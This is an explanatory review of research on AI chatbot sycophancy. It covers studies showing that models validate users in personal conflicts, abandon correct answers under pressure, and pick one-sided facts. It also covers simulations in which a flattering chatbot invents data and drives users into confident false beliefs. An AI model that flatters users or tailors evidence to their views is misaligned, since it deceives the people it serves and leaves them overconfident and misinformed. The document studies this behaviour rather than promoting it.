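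Researchers can check whether a chatbot yields on facts by comparing its reply with the correct answer. Validation is harder to identify because it can happen even when a chatbot contradicts the user, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. For example, a chatbot that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" is disagreeing with the user in a flattering way. Because no external truth settles most personal conflicts, the researchers compared the chatbots with other people.

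### Agreement in personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, all since overtaken by newer models. They used 3,027 general advice requests, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as putting an old supervisor's signature on a document, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in all 2,000 posts. The models cleared the writer in 51% of these posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, counting only replies that took a clear side.

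The study's best-known figure is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. This is a difference in percentage points, and Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* applies it to the advice requests and the Reddit posts combined. A preprint of the same study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists the counts for the advice requests. People endorsed the asker in 39% of the replies that took a clear side, while the models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. On the Reddit posts the gap was 51 points. The human rate there was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts in which the crowd blamed the writer, so a relative increase can't be calculated.

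Most replies didn't take a clear side, and the researchers left these out of the percentages. Counting every reply to the advice requests, people approved of the asker's conduct in 12% and disapproved in 19%, while GPT-4o approved in 19% and disapproved in 2%. GPT-4o approved somewhat more often than people did, but the larger difference was that it hardly ever disapproved.

To find out whether users like this, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts whose writers other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. In one post, the writer had announced a pregnancy at the home of a brother whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, 800 people described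 a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as reasonable for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and morally unacceptable for the other half.

In all three experiments, participants rated the agreeing replies higher in quality, by 9% to 15%. They trusted the agreeing AI 6% to 9% more in the live chat and in the imagined-conflict experiment that varied the reply's style, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Those who read the agreeing replies were also surer they had been right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeing one.

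These experiments had no neutral version, so they don't fully separate a liking for agreement from a dislike of condemnation. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, the critical AI condemned everyone, including people who may have done nothing wrong and so had good reason to rate it lower. This is less of a problem in the experiments with Reddit posts, because Reddit users had already judged the writer to be in the wrong, though they could be mistaken.

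Stanford University also reports that participants called the agreeing and the critical AI objective "at the same rate", and concludes that people couldn't tell when an AI was being sycophantic. The evidence for that conclusion is thin. According to the preprint, the researchers used a model to search participants' written reflections for remarks that the AI was fair or unbiased. Such remarks appeared in 7% of reflections on the agreeing AI and 8% of those on the critical one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .18). Nine in ten participants didn't bring the subject up, so we don't know whether they thought their AI was objective. But some people clearly did think a chatbot was fair when it had been instructed to side with them.

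### An accurate assistant with lower ratings

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different degrees of sycophancy. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. The default version got no extra instructions, so it showed the model's ordinary behaviour. The mildly sycophantic version was told to affirm the user first and raise concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic version was told never to say that the user was wrong.

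They first ran all four through published tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods that the search experiment also used. Other tests covered the remaining forms of sycophancy, with another model as judge.

| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general knowledge, with no pressure | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
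| Accuracy on TruthfulQA after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Validated the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Cleared both sides of the same conflict | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Kinder feedback on work the user said she liked (50% = no effect) | 65% | 95% | 92% | 90% |

The first row shows that the instructions didn't change the model's knowledge, but they strongly affected whether it kept a correct answer. The forms of sycophancy also didn't always increase together. The two sycophantic versions validated users equally often, but the strong one abandoned correct answers far more readily. The default version praised work that the user liked as readily as either of them, but it was better at keeping correct answers.

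Next, 200 people in the United States each discussed three topics with one of the versions: content moderation on social media, the four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the other three on respect for their views, and 0.5 to 0.6 lower on overall satisfaction. They rated it about 0.5 below the default on trust. A company that chose among the four by satisfaction would have rejected the only one that usually stayed objective under pressure.

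However, neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust, perhaps because the default was already agreeable. In three tests of agreement with stated opinions, it took the user's side on 72% to 80% of questions, where 50% would be neutral. Naveed and Fain suspect that ordinary training made it that way. Its average satisfaction rating was also 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for a higher score. Participants exchanged about three and a half messages per topic with each version, so message counts would not have distinguished the versions.

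These results don't show that people preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, and the topics under discussion had no correct answer. Nobody who rated the objective version had seen it keep them from making an error. People also rated whether the AI "treated my viewpoint respectfully", which they could fairly judge without considering accuracy.

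A second study measured whether the feedback improved people's writing. Another 198 people wrote two emails, complaining about a wrong delivery and about noisy neighbours, and revised them after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the versions. A model then graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without information about which version had given the feedback. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average. Their final quality did not differ significantly between versions, even though people with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, as nearly two thirds of the participants already described their English as advanced.

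### Accuracy and feeling understood

People may rate agreement highly because they take it as a sign of accuracy, and this can be quite reasonable. In an invented example, Nadia is 80% sure that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China, and she thinks that a chatbot gets three in four questions of this kind right. By her own reckoning, the chance that its answer is correct is

if it agrees with her: (0.8 × 0.75) ÷ (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 92%

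if it disagrees: (0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 43%

Suppose Nadia is confident that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Even if she doesn't want flattery, she should judge an answer that disagrees with her more likely wrong than right and rate it lower. But the wall isn't visible from the Moon, so the correct answer gets the lower rating. If most of her beliefs are true, judging answers by them will serve her well on most questions. It fails when she is confidently mistaken, which is when she most needs correction.

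In personal matters, people also seem to like agreement because it gives them company. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 people to describe a situation they wanted advice on. Each person then had a three-turn conversation with each of three unlabelled AIs: a sycophantic one that supported their view, a neutral one that laid out several perspectives without taking a side, and a challenging one that offered counterarguments. When asked which AI they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. The order of the conversations made no difference.

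When explaining their choice, people who picked the sycophantic AI were more likely than others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging AI to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective.

In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI and then rated several kinds of support. The sycophantic AI scored about half a standard deviation higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and nearly three quarters higher on recognizing participants' strengths (d = 0.73). Ratings of practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly (d = 0.07). So people can distinguish comfort from information when asked about each separately. A thumbs-up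 combines the two in one rating. Cheng and colleagues' single question about quality may have done the same, which may be why they found that agreement raised quality ratings.

The preference for agreement doesn't seem to wear off quickly. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with one of the three AIs over 12 sessions or, as a control, talked to none. Those with the sycophantic AI consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than the other AI groups did, and felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier sessions. Compared with the neutral group, they gained no intellectual humility (the readiness to admit that one might be wrong) and were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Still, someone who is upset may need to feel understood more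 than they need a second opinion.

### Disagreement or its tone

Perhaps people dislike the way chatbots disagree rather than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their study can't settle this. Their objective version was told to disagree, but also to be direct, skip unnecessary praise, keep its replies short and admit uncertainty in phrases such as "I am not certain, but". Short replies and admitted uncertainty could each lower ratings, since voters in Chatbot Arena favoured longer answers and Gaertig and Simmons found that people think less of advisers who say they aren't sure.

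Cheng and colleagues ran a better test in one of their experiments with Reddit posts. They wrote each reply in a machine-like style and again in the style of a close friend. The machine-like critical reply told the writer with the pregnancy news that their actions were "poorly thought out", and suggested that such insensitivity might be why the sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The friendly one made the same criticism gently and ended by saying "I'm here for you". The estimates in the preprint imply the following gains from agreement, on scales of about seven points:

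| | Gain from agreement, machine-like style | Gain from agreement, friendly style |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of returning | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Trust in its morals | 0.61 | −0.02 |

When the criticism was friendly, agreement kept only about a third of its advantage in quality ratings and had none in moral trust. This suggests that much of the penalty for criticism is for its tone. In the published paper, only the drop in agreement's moral trust advantage remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so the other drops may be partly chance. Participants' views of their own conduct shifted by almost the same amount whether or not the style was friendly, so friendliness didn't blunt the criticism. If this holds up, a chatbot could tell people unwelcome things without lowering its ratings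 much, if it did so kindly.

Other results suggest that tone isn't the whole explanation. In the live chat, both versions of GPT-4o were instructed to be polite, respectful and empathic, yet people rated the agreeing one 0.46 points higher for quality. In the choice experiment, all three AIs had the same instructions on tone, and most people didn't choose the neutral one even though it disagreed with nobody. The neutral AI may have seemed colder, though, because Ibrahim and colleagues used a second pass to strip validating language from its replies, and it is hard to remove all the validation without losing warmth.

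So kind wording probably recovers some, and perhaps most, of the ratings that a chatbot loses by disagreeing. No experiment here has compared blunt and kind corrections of a user's false belief, which is the comparison that matters most for factual questions.

### What users notice

Plenty of people know that chatbots flatter them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the large Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, dating from the second half of 2025. The most obvious sign was stock praise at the start of a reply, which called any question "Perfect" or "Fantastic". Some users tested the chatbot. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup pitched it deliberately bad business ideas, and it backed every one. Others compared its replies with those of other chatbots,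 or noticed that it reversed itself when they rephrased the question. Many then wrote instructions telling it to be more critical.

Some users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation wrote that they sought out affirmation as emotional support, and Noshin and colleagues argue that removing it entirely might be a mistake. Their study can't show how common any of this is, because they searched for posts using words related to sycophancy and so mostly found people who had already noticed it and cared enough to write.

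Apart from spotting stock praise, these methods require knowledge or effort. The startup founder could recognize the bad ideas because he or she had made them bad on purpose. Someone with an honest but mistaken idea, who asks once and gets a warm reply, has nothing to compare it with. Validation can also be hard to notice when it is worded like a counsellor's report. Stanford University describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. One model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

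Trusting a reply less also offers limited protection against its influence. In one of their experiments with Reddit posts, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a person had written a reply and the other half that an AI had written the same reply. Participants who were told it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality 0.64 points lower, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much.

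Obvious flattery can make people trust a chatbot less. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either kept to its opinion or shifted it towards the user's, and was either complimentary or neutral in manner. When it shifted its opinion and also paid compliments, participants grew sceptical and found it less genuine. When it shifted its opinion in a neutral manner, they noticed the change much less, and many found the chatbot more authentic for it. The topic was a matter of opinion, so a change of mind could be honest. But a developer who responded to user complaints by removing only the compliments could end up with a chatbot that people trust more and that still gives in when they are wrong.

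## How agreement raises certainty without raising accuracy

A chatbot that gives in on a factual question leaves the user with a false belief. It can also mislead her by selecting which true things to mention. Suppose she thinks a diet works, and the chatbot tells her about five people who lost weight on it. All five cases may be real, and she will become more certain that the diet works. Yet the chatbot could have found five such people whether the diet works for most people who try it or for almost nobody.

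Batista and Griffiths (2026) built a mathematical model of this problem and tested it on people. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite the result as evidence that using AI may heighten confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in ways that favour one's existing beliefs, but their own, larger experiment suggests the opposite.

### Examples that fit the user's hypothesis

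In the model, a user has a hypothesis and an assistant supplies examples. An impartial assistant draws its examples from the world. An agreeable one draws them from the user's hypothesis, so she sees the kind of examples she would expect if she were right. She assumes these examples are a fair sample of the world and updates on them correctly, using Bayes' rule. If A is her hypothesis and B is a rival, each example multiplies her odds of A over B by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the example if A is true divided by its chance if B is true.

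Examples drawn from A are mostly ones that A makes more likely than B does, so they tend to push the odds up. The size of the push is easiest to see with logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition. Averaged over all the examples that the agreeable assistant might pick, each one adds

sum over examples of P(example | A) × log [P(example | A) ÷ P(example | B)]

to the logarithm of her odds. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only if the two hypotheses give every example the same probability. Nothing in it refers to which hypothesis is true. So the user grows surer of A at the same average rate whether A is true or false. Examples from the world would, on average, raise the odds of A if A were true and lower them if B were.

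Her only mistake is about how the examples were chosen. If she knew that the assistant would pick examples to fit A whether A or B were true, she would see that they were equally likely either way. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the examples would give her no reason to change her confidence in A. Polished prose likewise stops being evidence of truth once true and false answers are equally polished.

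In an invented example, Ruth is trying to work out the rule that generates sets of three numbers, or triples. She has narrowed it down to two rules that she thinks are equally likely. Rule A, "even numbers that go up in twos", allows 20 triples. Rule B is broader and allows 200, including all 20 of A's. Under each rule, every allowed triple is equally likely, so a triple that fits A has a 1/20 chance of appearing if A is the rule and a 1/200 chance if B is.

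Suppose Ruth is trying to work out whether a rule for number triples is A, which allows 20 triples, or B, which allows those and 180 others. The rule is B, but she tells an agreeable assistant that she suspects A, and it shows her 10-12-14, which fits both. If she treats this as a random example of the rule, her odds for A rise from even to (1/20) ÷ (1/200), or 10 to 1. A second triple that fits A raises them to 100 to 1. Nine in ten of the triples B allows, such as 2-8-20, would have refuted A at once.

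| Triples seen | Ruth's confidence in A if every triple fits A | Chance that A is still possible if the triples are a random sample from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 10% |
| 2 | 99% | 1% |

Ruth is 99% sure that she is right after seeing two triples chosen to please her. If the triples had been chosen at random, she would almost certainly have learned that she was wrong. A fact-checker would find no fault with either pair, since rule B allows all the triples.

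### The number-guessing experiment

The puzzle Batista and Griffiths gave their participants dates from 1960. As *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 people were right the first time they announced an answer, though 21 eventually found the rule. Those who more often tried triples that contradicted their current guess found it sooner.

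In the new version, 557 people received triples from an AI, and the hidden rule was even numbers. One group used a GPT-based chatbot with no special instructions. Other groups received triples meant either to confirm or to disconfirm their guess, and one group received random triples that fit the true rule. In the first and third rounds, participants rated how likely their guess was to be right.

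| Source of the triples | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| AI that confirmed the guess | +9.5 |
| Ordinary chatbot | +5.4 |
| AI that disconfirmed the guess | −20.6 |
| Random triples that fitted the rule | −56.8 |

Of the people who saw random triples, 29.5% discovered the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the ordinary chatbot, which nobody had told to agree. Batista and Griffiths suggest that when a user states a guess and asks for help, a model may treat this as a request to verify the guess.

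The random triples did more to correct people's confidence than to teach them the rule, which seven in ten in that group never found. But a person who has learned that her guess is wrong is better calibrated than one who still believes it. The ordinary chatbot's users became only slightly surer, and mainly lacked a reason to become less sure.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary chatbot behaved like the one designed to confirm. The difference in confidence between the two groups could easily be chance (p = .159), and the groups also passed an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. But the researchers set the limit for "small enough" at 11.3 points, which is more than either group's confidence rose. For discovery rates the limit was 11.9 points, twice the ordinary chatbot's own rate. The two chatbots may well have had similar effects, but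 the evidence is weaker than the word "equivalent" suggests.

The comparison with random triples has a weakness too, because that group had the most missing final ratings (16.1%). If the people who stopped answering were unusually confused or stubborn, the average for the rest would be a biased estimate of the fall in confidence. The missing ratings can't account for the whole fall of nearly 57 points, but they make its exact size uncertain.

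The puzzle also favours the theory because most people who see 2-4-6 guess a rule that is too narrow. Any triple that fits their guess also fits the true rule, so confirming examples cannot expose the error. Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing cases that fit one's guess can be sensible, because some of them will fail if the true rule is narrower than the guess. For example, someone who guesses "even numbers" when the rule is "even numbers that go up in twos" can discover the mistake by proposing 2-8-20.

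People also have little at stake in a guess about numbers. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that long-held political or social beliefs may be harder to shift, but they think the effect could be stronger for those beliefs, because developers train models to avoid giving offence. Since every participant received examples from an AI, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one.

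### Belief spirals in ideal reasoners

Over a long conversation, small increases in confidence could add up. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) retells the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. A single case can't show how much the chatbot's agreement contributed. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum (2026) asked whether agreement could make even someone who reasons perfectly confident in a false belief.

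Their simulated user is undecided about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has the same steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. At 70% confidence in "yes", she says yes 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees several pieces of data.
3. With a fixed probability, called the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and it may make the data up. Otherwise it picks a piece of data at random and reports it truthfully.
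4. The user assumes that the report is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule.

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports on 10,000 such conversations, each 100 rounds long, at every sycophancy rate. The researchers counted how often users became more than 99% sure of the false answer. Even at a sycophancy rate of 10%, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At 100%, it happened to half of the users, the same rate as a coin toss. A chatbot that always agrees and can invent its data gives users no information about the truth, so they become sure of whichever answer they happen to favour early on.

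Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies, one of which was to stop the chatbot from inventing data. False beliefs became less common, but they still increased with the sycophancy rate because the chatbot could choose which true data to report. The assistant did the same when it showed Ruth only triples that fitted her guess.

The other remedy was to make the user suspicious. She knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how often, so she estimated its sycophancy rate and the answer to her question together. This helped a great deal, but she still became sure of the false answer significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when the rate was between 10% and 50%. From 60% upwards the danger declined, because constant agreement is easy to detect. When the researchers combined the two remedies, the suspicious user did worse with a sycophantic chatbot that selected true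 facts than with one that invented data. They think this is because selected facts leave fewer signs of flattery.

Real people could resist a spiral better than the ideal reasoner that Chandra and colleagues treat as an upper limit. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot and, in the basic version, trusts it completely. Real people also talk to friends, read the news and ignore much of the advice they get, and any of these could protect them. The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require bad reasoning, but it can't show how often spirals happen, which The Decoder notes is still an open question.

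Konigsberg extended the model with a second conversation, in which the user talks to another person who assumes she is an honest informant. Konigsberg concludes that scepticism protects the user but does little to protect the people she talks to. In about 120,000 simulated trials, suspicious users almost never became deluded, compared with roughly 45% of trusting users at a high sycophancy rate, but they passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion to the listener as trusting users did.

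The result depends on Konigsberg's definition of distortion as the gap between the listener's final belief and the belief she would have reached if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. That gap includes the effect of missing information as well as falsehoods. A suspicious user who discounts most of what a flattering chatbot says learns little and has little to pass on, so the listener learns less than she could have but may not pick up anything false. The effect was also modest. Ten rounds of conversation with a trusting user who had talked to a fully sycophantic chatbot shifted the listener's beliefs by about 10 percent.

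### Political opinions

Experiments on real opinions also suggest that selected facts matter more than flattery. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, one instructed to question them, or one given no instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

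Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These shifts are small, but they came from a single short conversation. GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so the danger from an ordinary chatbot is less clear here than in the number puzzle.

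In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, and the researchers varied whether the chatbot supplied facts. When it did, people who talked to the agreeable version ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the disagreeable one. When it only validated or challenged them, the two groups' attitudes didn't differ. The biased-sampling model predicts roughly this, since a careful reasoner would update on a list of supporting facts but not on bare agreement.

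Enjoyment, however, depended mainly on validation, which was not the part of a reply that changed people's minds. If a developer removed the compliments and kept the one-sided facts, users would enjoy the product less but still come away overconfident, and enjoyment scores would not reveal that overconfidence. People also regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had designed both to take a side.

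Rathje and colleagues can't show that anyone became less accurate, because attitudes to abortion or gun control can't be scored as right or wrong. They found that people became more certain after hearing one side, which is a poor reason to be more certain. As of January 2026, according to Hedrih, the work had not been peer reviewed.

Conversations about less heated topics also had more effect on confidence than on opinion. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the four versions of their chatbot in how often people changed their minds about policy. But people who talked to the objective version were more likely to end up less confident than those who talked to the default. They were also less satisfied, and their loss of confidence may be one reason, although the study wasn't designed to test this.

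### When useful advice outweighs flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann gave each of 1,500 participants ten tasks from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as investing a sum of money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to give to another participant. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

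The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and overall it gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. Yet the chat brought the choices of people who had started out leaning in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The effect was significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and only one task showed significant movement the other way. If selected arguments were all that mattered, people would have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected people to move apart.

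Advice can make people agree more by pushing them all towards the same mistake, so closer agreement doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. But in the tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate than those who decided alone, so it was useful as well as sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann think its replies contained enough information to outweigh their slant, and results from the more sycophantic version support this. That version was 59 points more likely to mention supporting arguments than opposing ones, and people who used it agreed less than those who used the ordinary chatbot, though not significantly less than those who had no chatbot (p = .34).

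When a user is deciding how to invest, a chatbot can explain something she didn't know even while it tells her that her first thought was a good one. The number puzzle left little room for this, because the chatbot's examples were almost the only evidence participants had, and a slanted selection of them was of little use. The harm from sycophancy should therefore be greatest where the user depends on the chatbot for evidence about one particular belief, and smaller where she mainly lacks general knowledge.

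Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had also formed their leanings only moments earlier, about problems most of them had probably never considered. People change their minds more easily about how much to invest in an experiment than about abortion. So these results don't necessarily conflict with those of Rathje and colleagues, particularly since ordinary GPT-4o did not make people's political attitudes more extreme either.

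Confidence also rose, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 in tasks that depended on personal preference. Accuracy improved in the tasks with a correct answer, so some of the extra confidence there was justified. Determining whether all of it was justified would require comparing each person's stated confidence with the outcome, rather than relying on an average change. The preference tasks had no correct answer, so confidence in them can't be checked this way.

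As in Naveed and Fain's study, people did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. They found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again, although the evidence for that last difference is weak (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like. When they sent the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models, their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average.

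## The illusion of understanding after a good explanation

A user who asks a chatbot how something works can come away overconfident even when the answer was accurate and balanced. She may believe she understands it when she couldn't explain it to anyone else, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion affects ratings because someone who feels that an explanation taught her a lot has good reason to click the thumbs-up.

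### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, their participants went through these steps:

1. They learned to rate understanding on a 7-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
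3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, showing how each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required an understanding of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants rated their understanding higher before writing explanations than afterwards. Trying to explain a zipper doesn't make anyone forget how zippers work, so the first rating was probably too high. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) makes the same point, that adults recognize their illusion of understanding by trying to give the explanation. Researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts.

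Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (the plots of movies) or procedures (how to cook pasta). If people were equally overconfident about everything, or if writing explanations were simply discouraging, ratings should have fallen about as much for every kind of knowledge.

Gaps in knowledge of facts and procedures are easier to notice than gaps in understanding of a mechanism. Someone who needs the capital of Norway knows at once whether she remembers it, and someone who says she can cook pasta has probably done it. With a mechanism, knowing a few correct pieces can feel like understanding the whole. Most people know that a zipper has teeth and that the slider pushes them together, but they may never have needed to know why the teeth stay together.

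Some of the drop may occur because people misread the first question. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not a lecture on radio waves. Likewise, a person who rates her understanding of a can opener may be thinking of how to use one. When she then has to describe the mechanism, she learns what the researchers meant and lowers her rating. Wording the question so that it is clearly about the mechanism also lowers ratings.

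Such a person may not be overconfident, but her first rating is still a poor guide to whether she understands the mechanism. Product surveys are ambiguous in the same way. A user who answers yes to "Did this help you understand?" may mean only that her speaker now plays music.

### Reading someone else's explanation

Rozenblit and Keil's participants began with what they already knew about zippers, but a chatbot user has just read an explanation, which seems to strengthen the illusion. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* lists several reasons why viewers of such videos may overrate what they have learned. One is that people seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding of things explained to them. They follow an account of what happens and assume they also know why. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) adds that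 even a scientifically accurate video can have this effect, and suggests giving viewers tasks that show them what they haven't understood.

Reading an explanation is much easier than producing one. The text supplies the steps in order and the links between them, so the reader only has to agree that each step follows from the last. If the prose is fluent, she will agree readily.

In an invented example, Leila asks a chatbot how a refrigerator works. It correctly explains that a liquid takes up heat as it evaporates in pipes inside the cabinet, an electric compressor squeezes the vapour, and the vapour gives off its heat to the room as it condenses in pipes at the back. Leila follows the explanation and rates her understanding at 6 out of 7. A researcher then asks whether she could cool her kitchen by leaving the refrigerator door open. She says yes, although the explanation gave her nearly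 everything she needed to work out that the kitchen would get warmer. The pipes at the back give off all the heat the refrigerator takes in, plus the heat from the electricity it uses.

### Searching and self-rated knowledge

Searching for an explanation can make people feel more knowledgeable about unrelated subjects too. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on this, each with at least 302 participants, according to Real Good Center's *Google this* (2015). People who had looked up explanations online rated themselves better able to answer unrelated questions than people who hadn't searched. Fisher and his co-authors concluded that searchers mistake information they can look up for knowledge in their own heads.

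Participants might reasonably have assumed that they could keep using the internet, which would justify their higher ratings. To address this, the researchers asked people to predict how active their brains would be while they answered, with more activity representing better explanations. A search engine can't add to that activity, yet people who had searched still predicted more of it. According to the paper's summary, quoted by Information Literacy (2015), the effect persisted when the researchers controlled for time spent, content viewed and freedom to choose what to search for. According to the same blog, it appeared even when the search turned up nothing.

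Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect and extended it over four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than did people who read the same explanations without searching. The extra confidence therefore came from the act of searching.

A chatbot user types a query, as a searcher does, but gets one finished text to read. These experiments don't show whether she is more like a searcher or more like someone reading an explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes answers easier to get. Citing Fisher's work and Lisa Messeri's, it suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily ask an AI. It also warns that readers may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because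 they trust its source. Both ideas are plausible, but the essay presents them as possibilities, not findings.

### Explaining policies

If trying to explain something shows people how little they understand, it might also make them less dogmatic. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) tested this with political policies. They suspected that people hold extreme views partly because they oversimplify how a policy would work, and that having to explain the policy would make the complications obvious.

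An abstract quoted in Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports that people who explained policies in detail rated their own understanding lower and took more moderate positions. People who only listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy did not. In a further experiment, people who had explained a policy also donated less to political causes. The result was attractive because it suggested an easy way to reduce polarization.

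This finding has not held up. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), Crawford and Ruscio reported two close replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and a replication of the third with 343, all preregistered. None of the key effects was statistically significant. Participants did say they understood the policies less after trying to explain them, but their positions stayed as extreme as before, and they favoured their own political side just as much.

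FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also lists a failed 2023 replication by Walker and colleagues. According to the entry, people took more extreme positions when they explained their understanding of a policy, the reverse of the original effect.

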